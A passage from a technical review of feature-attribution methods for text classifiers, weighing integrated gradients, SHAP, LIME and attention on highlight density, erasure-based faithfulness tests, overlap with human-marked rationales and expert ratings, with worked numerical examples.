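Low confidence can have the same effect. Because of completeness, the scores for a text that barely changes the output sum to nearly zero, and they may be mostly noise. But a classifier can also be undecided because strong words cancel out. A text with one score of +3 and one of −3 has 2 effective tokens, and both get a deep colour.

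### Changing the density without changing the model

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, describe a family of methods for images in which density is almost a free choice. At each step along the path, the methods divide the change in output among the inputs, using weights that add up to 1. In integrated gradients, the weights are roughly proportional to the gradients. A method called IDGI uses the squared gradients. Myana and colleagues' own method, ERIG, applies softmax to the squared gradients after dividing them by a setting τ. If three inputs have gradients of 2, 1 and 1, the weights are:

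| Weighting | Weights | Effective number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.7 |
| Squared gradient | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 2.0 |
| ERIG, τ = 0.5 | 0.995, 0.002, 0.002 | 1.0 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 2.4 |
| ERIG, τ = 100 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.0 |

The network and the path are the same in every row. Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 by experiment. ERIG's average lead over the next-best method was only 0.44% on three tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their scores. As Myana and colleagues point out, such tests depend only on the order of the scores, so a method could do well on them and still concentrate the scores far too much or too little.

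The settings of integrated gradients, such as the baseline, also affect how dense the highlighting is. For "not good", the scores were 0.5 and −1.5 with the empty text as the baseline, giving 1.6 effective tokens. With the baseline halfway towards "good", they were 0.25 and −2.25, giving 1.2.

Summing the absolute values of a token's scores across its embedding numbers, instead of the signed values, tends to make highlights denser. For example, three tokens with two embedding numbers each might be scored (+2, +2), (+1, −1) and (+1, −1). The signed sums are 4, 0 and 0, which give 1 effective token. The absolute sums are 4, 2 and 2, which give 2.7 effective tokens.

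### Several words that make the same point

In the model where either "superb" or "brilliant" was enough for a positive verdict, integrated gradients split the credit equally between the two words when a review contained both, giving it 2 effective tokens instead of 1. A classifier that relies only on keywords can therefore produce dense highlights on reviews with several redundant keywords.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), attention scores also divided credit between whole passages that overlapped. The paper proposes RISE, a method that credits each passage only with information the rest of the text can't supply. This makes the explanation more compact, but it can hide evidence. If two passages are identical, neither gets credit, even though the model may depend on having at least one of them.

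*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) treats splitting credit between duplicate features as a fault. It tested DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, on sensor data in which two features gradually became copies of each other. DeepSHAP kept giving credit to both, but by the paper's standard the credit should have shifted to just one. That seems too strict for text. If a review contains "superb" twice, highlighting only one would suggest that deleting it changes the verdict.

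### When the model is the cause

Density sometimes reflects the model. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied integrated gradients to networks they had trained in different ways. One was adversarial training, which alters each example slightly, within a fixed limit, in the direction that most increases the network's error. They measured density with the Gini index of the absolute scores, which is 0 if all scores are equal and close to 1 if a few dominate.

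Adversarial training made the scores considerably sparser on two collections of small images, with little loss of accuracy. Chalasani and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this training shrinks the weights of weakly informative features more than ordinary training does in single-layer networks. Penalising large weights had almost the same effect on simple models but a much smaller effect on deep networks. Because the method for computing the scores stayed the same, the training is a plausible cause of the difference in sparsity, though none of the networks was a transformer.

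### Toxic comments and lists of top words

Two studies seem to disagree about integrated gradients. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that it spreads its scores more widely than SHAP does. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, report that it gives short, concentrated lists that leave out relevant words.

Dhara and Sheth fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news websites. It was 94% accurate on 4,000 test comments but missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones. SHAP put most of its weight on a few explicit insults, while integrated gradients also highlighted many surrounding words. The toxic comments that the classifier missed tended to be indirect or rhetorical, and their scores were weak and diffuse. Dhara and Sheth take this as a sign that it didn't pick up subtle toxicity.

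If the scores explain the logit for "toxic", completeness predicts weak scores for a missed comment, which may barely raise that logit. Weak scores confirm that the classifier missed the toxicity, which its label already showed, but they don't explain why. The study also links long comments to broad highlights and short comments to narrow ones. Dhara and Sheth attribute the breadth in long comments to long-range dependencies, but noise alone would produce the same pattern.

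One of Dhara and Sheth's examples shows that a classifier can be confident even when its attribution scores are diffuse. The classifier gave a comment a 99.7% probability of being non-toxic, and the eight highest scores ranged from 0.221 for "away" to 0.066 for "Energy". Those eight scores alone make 6.9 effective tokens. One reason may be that "non-toxic" mostly means the absence of insults, and highlighting can only mark words that are present. Dhara and Sheth describe selected cases without measuring density or running an erasure test, so it is unclear how typical these patterns are.

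Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to classify sentiment, hate speech and fake news. They compared integrated gradients with SHAP, principal component analysis (PCA) and their own method, which looks for recurring patterns in how the model's internal state changes from token to token. They had GPT-4.1 rank the words to decide which were relevant. They kept each method's top 20 tokens for sentiment and top 10 for the other tasks.

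The paper's example lists only partly support the description of integrated gradients highlighting as short and concentrated. The lists come from Llama and Qwen, for one negative review and one hateful post.

| List | Integrated gradients | SHAP | PCA | Joshi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative review, Llama | 16 | 12 | 16 | 19 |
| Negative review, Qwen | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 |
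| Hateful post, Llama | 7 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Hateful post, Qwen | 9 | 5 | 11 | 11 |

On the negative review, the lists from integrated gradients are as long as those from PCA. Joshi and colleagues say that integrated gradients risks leaving out "noise" and "constant", but Qwen's list includes both words, and Llama's leaves out only "constant". They also count the repetition of "use" as instability, but the review contains "use" twice, so two entries are correct.

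Integrated gradients has a longer list than SHAP in all four cases, which fits Dhara and Sheth's finding. But list length is a poor measure of density. The lists contain almost no function words, so their length probably depends mostly on how many function words were dropped from the top tokens.

Leaving out relevant words doesn't imply sparse scores either, because dense scores can have the same effect. If 60 tokens have nearly equal scores, a list of the top 20 must omit 40 of them. SHAP also means different things in the two studies. Joshi and colleagues used GradientSHAP, which averages gradients much as integrated gradients does, while Dhara and Sheth describe SHAP as a method that works without access to the model's internals.

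The omitted words may also have mattered little to the models, since a classifier does not necessarily use the words that GPT-4.1 considers relevant. Joshi and colleagues masked the top tokens from each method except SHAP and measured how much accuracy fell. Masking the tokens chosen by integrated gradients caused the largest loss in three of the nine comparisons, compared with four for PCA and two for their own method.

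### Why dense scores can win a soft erasure test

The tests that remove the top tokens use only the order of the scores, but a soft erasure test also uses their size. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise replaces the token's embedding with zeros. One version measures how well the remaining text preserves the output, and a higher result is better, unlike in the ordinary sufficiency test.

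Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that a test that keeps text in proportion to token scores favours methods with high average scores. If four tokens score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the test keeps 1.2 tokens on average. If they score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, it keeps 3. The second set preserves more of the model's output because more of the text is left.

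Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the power that makes their average equal a target. Raising 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 to the power 4.6 gives about 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19, which also keeps 1.2 tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% of the text and summarise the results as the area under a curve. The table shows some of their results for a Llama model on IMDB reviews. Value zeroing scores a token by the effect of setting its internal representation to zero, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.

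| Method | Average number of words kept | Original result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

In the original test, random scores beat integrated gradients, attention and value zeroing. After the correction, random scores came last, although they were the most evenly spread. Huang and Chan conclude that the corrected test doesn't reward density by itself. This is clearest when the test measures how well the kept words preserve the output. In the version that removes the high-scored words, random scores and integrated gradients both averaged 0.499 for a Mistral model over five datasets.

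### A comparison that could support a claim about the model

A study can show that one model focuses on fewer words than another only if it keeps everything except the model the same. Proietti and colleagues came close to this design, but varied the task instead of the model. They used five language models to predict the next word of a *Harry Potter* chapter and to predict the brain activity of eight people who had read it. Both tasks used the same text, models and attribution methods.

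For each task, Proietti and colleagues ranked the words by integrated gradients and found the smallest set that held a given share of the attribution, from 1% to 98%. They did the same with gradient times input and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. They also masked the top words to check that these mattered for the task. The two tasks relied on largely different words. Attribution for next-word prediction fell mostly on the beginning and end of the text, while attribution for brain activity was spread more broadly over recent words.

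A similar comparison of two classifiers would need these steps:

1. Use the same texts for both classifiers, and report the results separately for short and long texts.
2. Train each classifier several times with different random seeds. If two copies of the same classifier differ as much as the two classifiers do, the difference in density means little.
3. Keep the explained output, attribution method, baseline, number of steps and summation the same. Repeat the analysis with a second baseline.
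4. Report the effective number of tokens together with the total change in output, and use one fixed colour scale for all texts.
5. Remove the top tokens one by one and count how many removals it takes to halve the change in output from the baseline. Do the same with random tokens.

The last step checks density directly, which a ranking score can't do. If one classifier relies on fewer words than another, its output should fall after fewer removals. Redundant words can complicate this test, so the study should also remove words in groups.

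A claim that the classifier uses context also needs an experiment that adds the same word to different texts. In the "not good" model, adding "good" to an empty text raises the logit by 2, but adding it to "not" lowers the logit by 1. A classifier that only counts keywords would change the logit by the same amount both times.

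## Comparing highlights with words marked by people

Unlike the experiments so far, tests of plausibility usually rely on people to say which words justify a label. Annotators read a text and its label and mark these words, which form a human rationale. A program then measures how much the highlighted tokens overlap with the marked ones. The annotators never see the highlight, so it can't sway them as it can sway experts who rate a finished highlight.

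### How people mark the words

Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, asked crowd workers to highlight the words that made them see a text as a gender stereotype. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, asked annotators to bold the words that made them associate a sentence with a label. Under both instructions, annotators decide how many words to mark and whether to mark one word or the whole phrase around it.

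Hospitals record each diagnosis as a code, such as E11.9 for type 2 diabetes without complications. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), an annotator with a medical degree read 150 discharge summaries and marked everything that supported each code, including indirect evidence such as a drug. The annotator marked 36 passages per summary, with an average length of 5.4 tokens.

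MDACE, an older collection of marked hospital records, has only 14 passages per document, with an average length of 2.1 tokens. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* that if hypertension appears several times in a record, the annotators may have marked only the first mention. A highlight on the second mention then counts as an error. Some studies therefore also report position-independent matches, which accept the same word anywhere in the document.

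Sparse marking also causes trouble when a text contains several good reasons for its label. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", an annotator looking for just enough evidence may mark only "superb". A highlight on both words then looks half wrong, although either word would justify the label.

Annotators often mark whole phrases, while highlights tend to pick out single words. In *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Wagner and Foster (2023) compared highlights with phrases such as "good quality" that annotators had marked in laptop and restaurant reviews. They excluded function words because annotators had included them in the phrases and the highlighting methods mostly had not.

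When several people mark the same text, researchers must also decide whose marks to use. Jeyaraj and Delany had three workers mark each text and built two sets of rationales. One has the words that at least two workers marked, in 1,328 texts, and the other has the words that all three marked, in 540 texts. "Woman", "men", "man" and "male" make up about 25% of the marks in the two-worker set and 84% in the unanimous set. Requiring unanimity removed most of the words that describe a stereotype and kept those that name a gender.

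### Measuring the overlap

Suppose an expert marks tokens 3, 4 and 5 of a ten-token text, and an attribution method gives these scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The expert's marks are yes or no, so most measures first turn the scores into a set of highlighted tokens, for example the top three. If S is the highlighted set and R is the human rationale, then

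precision = |S ∩ R| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ R| / |R|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

intersection over union = |S ∩ R| / |S ∪ R|

Here |S ∩ R| is the number of tokens in both sets and |S ∪ R| is the number in at least one. Precision falls when the highlight includes unmarked tokens, and recall falls when it misses marked ones. Some papers call intersection over union the Jaccard index.

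The three highest-scoring tokens are 4, 5 and 9, and the expert marked two of them. Extending the highlight to the top five tokens adds tokens 3 and 1.

| Measure | Top three | Top five | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Token F1 of a random set of the same size | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
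| Intersection over union of a random set | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The chance level depends on the size of the highlight. If an expert marks m of n tokens, a random set of k tokens contains km/n of them on average, which gives an expected F1 of 2km / (n(k + m)). Highlighting five tokens instead of three raises the method's F1 by 0.08, but it raises the chance level by nearly as much. Highlighting the entire text gives an F1 of 0.46, which is higher than the expected F1 for three random tokens, even though it doesn't single out any words.

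For a single text, intersection over union equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures always rank highlights in the same order. Their values can be quite different, though, which matters when comparing papers. For example, an intersection over union of 0.37 corresponds to an F1 of 0.54.

Other measures use the whole ranking and need no cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve is often computed as the average of the precision at each marked token in the ranking. Here, tokens 4 and 5 rank first and second, both with a precision of 1, and token 3 ranks fourth, with a precision of 3/4, so the average is 0.92. The chance level is 0.45 for three marked tokens out of ten, but in a long text it is close to the share of tokens that people marked. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. This holds for 20 of the 21 pairs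 here, which gives 0.95, and chance is 0.5.

Rank correlation suits graded human judgements, such as the share of annotators who marked each word. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between word i's two ranks. If people rank four words 1, 2, 3, 4 and the method ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8. Chance is 0. The formula assumes that no two words tie, but in a real text most words tie at zero because nobody marked them, and the correlation then says little about the few that matter.

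### How many tokens count as highlighted

The number of highlighted tokens can matter as much as the scores. Wagner and Foster fine-tuned BERT to judge the opinion a review expresses about one aspect of a product, such as its battery. They compared the annotators' phrases with highlights from LIME and from gradient times input. They also tried integrated gradients but left it out of their published results because they found it no better than the plain gradients. Highlighting half of each sentence was the best fixed-length option, with an F1 of about 60%. When they kept the same word rankings but matched each highlight's length to the human rationale for that sentence, F1 rose to over 80%. Users wouldn't know the right length for a new review in advance, so the 60% is closer to what they would get.

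A badly chosen cut-off can make any method look poor. Li and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the most attention from three classifiers that assign diagnosis codes, and reported F1 scores between 3% and 9%. Their annotator marked about 13 tokens per code on average. If the 200 tokens were chosen for a single code, as the description of the method suggests, even a selection containing all 13 would score only about 12%.

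*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) sets the number of highlighted tokens to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset: three for single sentences from film reviews, nine for hate speech and 15 for CoLA, a collection of sentences that people judged for grammar. Most CoLA sentences are shorter than 15 words, so the methods had little chance to differ, and all the existing methods had F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.36 on that dataset.

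Mihaila's own method, ExpNet, learns from human rationales how to turn attention weights into token scores, and it chooses a different number of tokens for each text. It had the highest F1 on all three datasets. On AUROC, which does not depend on how many tokens are chosen, it led only on film reviews. Part of its advantage may therefore come from choosing a better number of tokens rather than ranking them better.

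Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, study a rule that picks the number of tokens, k, for each text from the scores themselves:

1. Keep a token only if its score is higher than those of both its neighbours.
2. Of these peaks, keep the ones above the average score of the text.

In the ten-token example, the peaks are at tokens 1, 4 and 9. Token 1 scores 0.25, below the average of 0.27, so the rule excludes it and k is 2. The rule also drops token 5, despite its high score, because it is next to token 4. F1 against the expert's three tokens falls from 0.67 to 0.40. But if tokens 3 to 5 form a phrase, the rule has found that phrase with a single token, so the rule is better suited to comparing phrases than words.

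Kamp and colleagues tested the rule on a DistilBERT classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People had marked four words per example on average. The rule selected between 4.5 and 7.3 tokens, depending on the attribution method. Raising the threshold in step 2 to the average of only the positive scores reduced the number of selected tokens to between 3.3 and 4.6.

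### Methods that pick different words from the same phrase

Two methods may highlight different words in the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues looked at article-noun phrases such as "the ships". In phrases that several methods had picked, the plain gradient almost always highlighted the noun, while gradient times input highlighted the article in about half of them. If agreement is measured by counting shared tokens, the methods disagree when one highlights the article and the other the noun, even though both picked the same phrase.

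The researchers split each sentence into short phrases with a parser and counted a phrase as highlighted if it contained at least one selected token. They compared six methods in pairs, scoring agreement as (1 + intersection over union) / 2. The score is 0.5 when two methods have no selections in common and 1 when their selections are identical.

| | Tokens | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between methods | 0.61 | 0.69 |
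| Same, as intersection over union | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Agreement between random selections | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Agreement of each method with its own shuffled scores | 0.56–0.60 | 0.64–0.69 |

The methods' lead over random selections grows from 0.07 for tokens to 0.12 for phrases, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that the methods agree more on phrases. However, the random selections were based on four tokens per text, and the dynamic rule usually picks more. The last row is a fairer comparison because it applies the dynamic rule to shuffled scores. Against the average of those figures, the methods lead by about 0.03 for both tokens and phrases. Most of the apparent gain comes from phrases being easier to match by chance.

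Some pairs agree well, such as LIME and SHAP, which reached 0.78 on tokens and 0.82 on phrases, far above their shuffled scores. Integrated gradients appears in two versions, as it did in the later study of random labels by Kamp and other colleagues. "Integrated Gradient" never agreed with another method more than with its own shuffled scores, and Kamp and colleagues call it unreliable. "Integrated Gradient × Input" reached 0.64 on tokens, against 0.58 for its shuffled scores. If the second version is the standard method in both studies, the criticism applies mainly to a variant. With the higher threshold for peaks, every method beat its shuffled scores.

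Counting phrases did not raise agreement between the methods and the human rationales. It also treats a highlight on "not" and a highlight on "good" as the same answer for "not good". That may be acceptable when comparing two long sentences, but in a sentiment task the difference between those words can decide the label.

### Studies that include integrated gradients

Jeyaraj and Delany fine-tuned BERT to recognise gender stereotypes and compared the words highlighted by four methods with those the crowd workers had marked. They repeated the comparison with classifiers for hate speech and for IMDB reviews. The table gives the average intersection over union between each method's highlighted words and the words that at least two of three workers had marked.

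| Method | Gender stereotypes | Hate speech | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Attention | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

How well the highlights match the words people marked depends much more on the task than on the method. Hate speech often contains an explicit slur, which both people and methods pick out. In the long film reviews, workers rarely chose the same words as each other. Only 92 of 850 positive reviews had any usable marks from two workers.

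On the unanimous marks for gender stereotypes, integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.26, while SHAP fell to 0.12. The study gives no margins of error, and the workers who marked the words were not experts. Jeyaraj and Delany also combined words from several methods, and the best combination scored 0.382, hardly more than the 0.379 for attention alone.

Another result from this study casts doubt on the cut-offs. SHAP, integrated gradients and attention shared more than 93% of their selected words with one another, whereas Zhou and colleagues found only weak agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients. Jeyaraj and Delany tuned each method's cut-off to fit the human marks, and the methods then selected more words than the workers did. If a cut-off is low enough to include almost every content word, different methods will agree regardless of their scores. Jeyaraj and Delany's study has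 no random baseline, so it is unclear whether an overlap of 0.36 is better than the overlap from highlighting all content words.

Mihaila reports a random baseline. The table shows token F1 for BERT classifiers with some of the methods the study tested. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's final hidden layer.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
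| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

Integrated gradients clearly beats chance only on hate speech. On film reviews, its 95% confidence interval (0.255 to 0.319) includes the random score. On grammar, every method except ExpNet scored below random, including integrated gradients. However, the random baseline marks each token with a fixed probability, while the attribution methods mark a fixed number of tokens, so the comparison mixes the quality of the ranking with the number of tokens selected.

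No existing method did well on every task. Grad-CAM was the best of them on hate speech but worse than random on film reviews, while LIME did well on film reviews but no better than random on hate speech. A developer therefore can't use a study of a different task to pick the most plausible method.

Both studies used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. This makes sense because people mark words that support the true label, while the highlights on a misclassified text are for a different label. But it leaves out the classifier's errors, which a person checking highlights may care about most.

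### Studies that use other methods

Medical coding has the most evidence from people with professional training. Most work before Edin and colleagues' study had used attention weights without testing alternatives. They compared nine existing methods, including integrated gradients, on MDACE and noticed that the methods often failed on different texts. They then proposed AttInGrad, which multiplies a token's attention weight by the size of its gradient times input, so a token scores high only when both are large. They found that this combination, which does not use integrated gradients, produced more plausible and more faithful highlights than earlier methods.

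Li and colleagues tested no gradient methods, only attention, a dictionary-like approach that links medical terms to codes, and language models asked to copy out the passages that support a given code. Google's Gemini 2 Flash did best, with a position-independent token F1 of 37.3%, compared with 6.1% for the term-linking approach.

Gemini's result shows that plausibility depends little on the classifier. Gemini received each code and looked for evidence, as a person would, so its passages can't reveal why a coding classifier chose that code. Its F1 for hypertension rose from 32% to 66% when the prompt included examples of the annotator's marking from five documents. A large part of the overlap thus depends on knowing how the annotator marks a text, including whether they mark abbreviations or every repetition of a term.

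Tropeano and colleagues examined how shrinking a model affects its highlights. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and computed highlights with LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs. Four annotators marked words in eight datasets, which included science questions, film reviews and tweets. Each annotator marked eight texts per dataset. Three of these were the same for all four annotators, so 23 different texts were marked in each dataset.

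Overlap with the human marks fell only slightly as the researchers removed layers, but the results of erasure tests changed much more. When they removed eight layers from Llama-2, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 77.7% to 76.5%, while comprehensiveness for LIME fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The top-ranked words stayed much the same, but removing them affected the answer less.

Tropeano and colleagues conclude that explanations can stay plausible while becoming less faithful. They may overstate how much faithfulness fell, because comprehensiveness also falls when a model becomes less confident, and *Normalized AOPC* showed that raw erasure scores are not comparable between models. The study also had so few marked texts that a moderate fall in overlap would be hard to detect. It still gives a good reason not to use overlap to check whether a modified model works as before.

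Wagner and Foster tested the human rationales as if they were highlights. They masked everything except the marked phrases in both training and test sentences, and trained new classifiers. These reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for classifiers that saw full sentences. The marked words evidently carry a strong signal that the ordinary classifier doesn't fully use. Part of the gain comes from the annotators having already picked out which phrase refers to the relevant aspect. In "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired", an ordinary classifier needs the word "service" to find the right opinion. A faithful highlight may therefore include "service", although the annotators marked only words that express an opinion.

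### Disagreement between annotators as a ceiling

If two experts mark different words in the same text, no highlight can match both perfectly. Studies often measure this disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two annotators differ on 10% of the words and chance would make them differ on 30%, alpha is 0.67.

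Mihaila reports alpha values for agreement between annotators of 0.84 for film reviews, 0.64 for grammar and 0.46 for hate speech. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, so they don't establish that highlights can come much closer to human judgement on film reviews than on hate speech. According to the paper's appendix, the two annotators for film reviews and grammar checked marks that a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had already made. They counted as agreeing when both left a suggestion unchanged, which probably raised alpha. The 0.46 comes from the original hate-speech dataset, for which three people marked each text. Tropeano and colleagues' annotators had values from 0.29 to 0.66, but each figure is based on only three texts.

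Alpha is also on a different scale from F1, so it can't serve directly as an upper limit for a method's F1. It is better to score one annotator against another with the same measure. Li and colleagues did this for some of the codes in 13 discharge summaries and found an F1 of 53.3% for tokens and 31.6% for exact passages. Gemini's token F1 of 37.3% is 70% of what a second trained annotator achieved.

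The two annotators differed mostly in how much they marked. The second annotator marked about 80% of the tokens the first had marked, but the first marked only 44% of the second's, so the second must have marked nearly twice as many. Both had instructions to highlight everything that supported a code. Because the dataset uses the first annotator's marks, highlights as extensive as the second annotator's would score lower on precision.

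A method can score higher against annotators than they score against each other. Suppose every annotator marks the same central word and one other word that nobody else marks. Any two annotators then have an F1 of 0.50, but a highlight on the central word alone scores 0.67 against each of them. A method can also exceed the agreement between annotators by learning one annotator's habits, as Gemini's improvement on hypertension suggests. Lower agreement between annotators doesn't always mean lower scores for the methods. Jeyaraj and Delany measured the overlap between the words that at least two workers had marked and those that all three had marked. It was 0.57 for gender stereotypes and 0.50 for hate speech, but all four methods did better on hate speech.

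Two radiologists may mark different findings in a report and both be right, because either finding supports the diagnosis. Disagreement among attribution methods is different, because methods applied to one classifier all describe the same decision. In the study by Kamp and colleagues, the methods' selections had an average intersection over union of just 0.22. Either some of those methods misrepresent the classifier, or they measure different things about it, and comparing their selections with human marks can't show which is the case.

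To make overlap scores easier to interpret, researchers can have at least three people independently mark every test text. They can then score each person's marks against the others', using the same measure and texts as for the highlights. Scoring a random selection of the same size gives a lower reference point. An F1 of 0.35 is close to chance if random selection scores 0.30 and an expert scores 0.80, but close to expert performance if those scores are 0.10 and 0.40.

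## Asking experts to rate highlights

An expert who sees a finished highlight can accept a word that they wouldn't have marked themselves, such as a second word of praise in a film review. A highlight can therefore get a good rating even if it would lose points when compared with words that experts had marked. The risk is that experts may accept a word only because it is highlighted.

Researchers often turn to people because attribution methods disagree. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared token rankings from several methods on 500 texts from each of five datasets. For a DistilBERT classifier of IMDB reviews, the rankings from integrated gradients and LIME had a Kendall correlation of only 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They advise practitioners to try various methods and let people judge whether the explanations fit human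 intuition. This would select the method whose explanations seem most plausible to people, which may not be the method that most faithfully reflects how the classifier reached its predictions.

### Four tasks under one name

"Expert evaluation" can mean at least four tasks. In one, experts score words before they see the model's scores. In another, they rate a finished highlight on a Likert-type scale, a short ordered scale such as 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). This is the closest to how a user would see the highlight, but you can't tell from a rating of 2 which words the expert objected to.

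Sorting the top-scored phrases into right and wrong is quicker and gives a simple percentage. However, the expert usually sees the phrases without their context, and the percentage can't show which important phrases the method missed.

Free comment can reveal problems that a rating scale doesn't cover, but a knowledgeable person can find a reason for almost any word. In *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, one clinical expert assessed the tokens with the highest integrated gradients scores in a model that predicts death in hospital. The researchers had already removed numbers and very short tokens, and they set aside common words such as "with" before discussing the top 20. Their commentary links "status", "reflex" and "shock" to patients' mental state, because delirium is a bad sign, but in intensive care "shock" more often means that the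 circulation is failing. The word looks like a plausible predictor of death under either reading, and neither reading is based on checking how the notes used it.

Many studies don't ask outside experts. Zhou and colleagues tested integrated gradients and SHAP with erasure and correlations, and judged for themselves that words such as "randomized" and "blind" were relevant to a study's rigour.

### A radiologist scores words in scan orders

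*Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, published in 2024, used scores for single words. Its classifiers assign one of ten MRI protocols based on a physician's reason for ordering a head or neck scan. The data were about 88,000 orders from one institution. Standard BERT reached an F1 of 0.89, and BioBERT, which is BERT trained further on biomedical papers, reached 0.92. BioBERT's accuracy was 93%, compared with 97% for human readers.

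The researchers averaged each word's integrated gradients score over all the orders for a protocol and left out words that occurred in fewer than three orders. A radiologist scored words 1 for a strong influence on the choice of protocol, 0.5 for a slight influence and 0 for none, and the researchers averaged these scores too. They then looked for words that scored high on both lists or on only one.

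| Protocol | High on both lists | High only for the radiologist | High only for BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | Words common in orders for this scan | "cyberknife" | "post", "stereo", "treatment", "rule", "date" |
| Seizure | "seizure", "epilepsy", "visualase" | Hippocampus, temporal lobe | Non-specific words |
| Stroke | Specific, common stroke terms | Symptoms of stroke, "cva" | Generic words |

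CyberKnife is a radiotherapy machine, Visualase is a laser treatment for seizures, and "cva" is a medical abbreviation for stroke. The researchers attributed "rule" and "date" to bias and concluded that BERT had failed to recognise anatomical and specialised terms. But an order that mentions the hippocampus may also contain the word "seizure", which could be enough for the classifier. So a low score for "hippocampus" doesn't show that BERT can't use the word. Running the classifier on orders that mention the hippocampus but not seizures would test this directly.

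An erasure test supported the scores themselves. Removing the highest-scored words lowered BERT's F1 from 0.89 to 0.62, while removing the lowest-scored words lowered it only to 0.86. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects the classifier to some degree. Removing random words would have been a stricter control, however, since the lowest-scored words probably include many that carry little meaning. The test also examined scores within single orders, not the averages over thousands of orders behind the radiologist's list.

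It is unclear whether the radiologist had seen the model's scores. According to the abstract, the radiologist "reviewed the resulting word importance scores", but the methods section describes the radiologist assigning scores to words. The agreement on "epilepsy" and "visualase" is evidence of plausibility if the radiologist worked independently, but some of it may come from deference to the model's scores if the radiologist had seen them.

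The radiologist's scale also had no negative values, although integrated gradients can give words negative scores. In one order, numbness pointed towards a stroke and a history of breast cancer pointed towards a brain metastasis. The radiologist could give a word that counts against the right protocol only a 0, the same score as an irrelevant word. Because there was only one radiologist, we also can't tell which differences from BERT another radiologist would have shared, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

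They also used the highlights to sort the classifier's errors. They called 28% of the errors flagrant, a category that includes cases where the order of the important words made no sense for the prediction. But the attribution method may be at fault when a highlight makes no sense, so the highlight shouldn't be used to categorize the classifier's error.

### Sorting phrases from care assessments

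In the German study of care benefits, Şerbetci and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each applicant's overall level of need for care and their level in six areas, such as mobility and self-sufficiency. They combined the attributions for single texts into scores for phrases of up to three words, and then into one ranking of phrases for each prediction.

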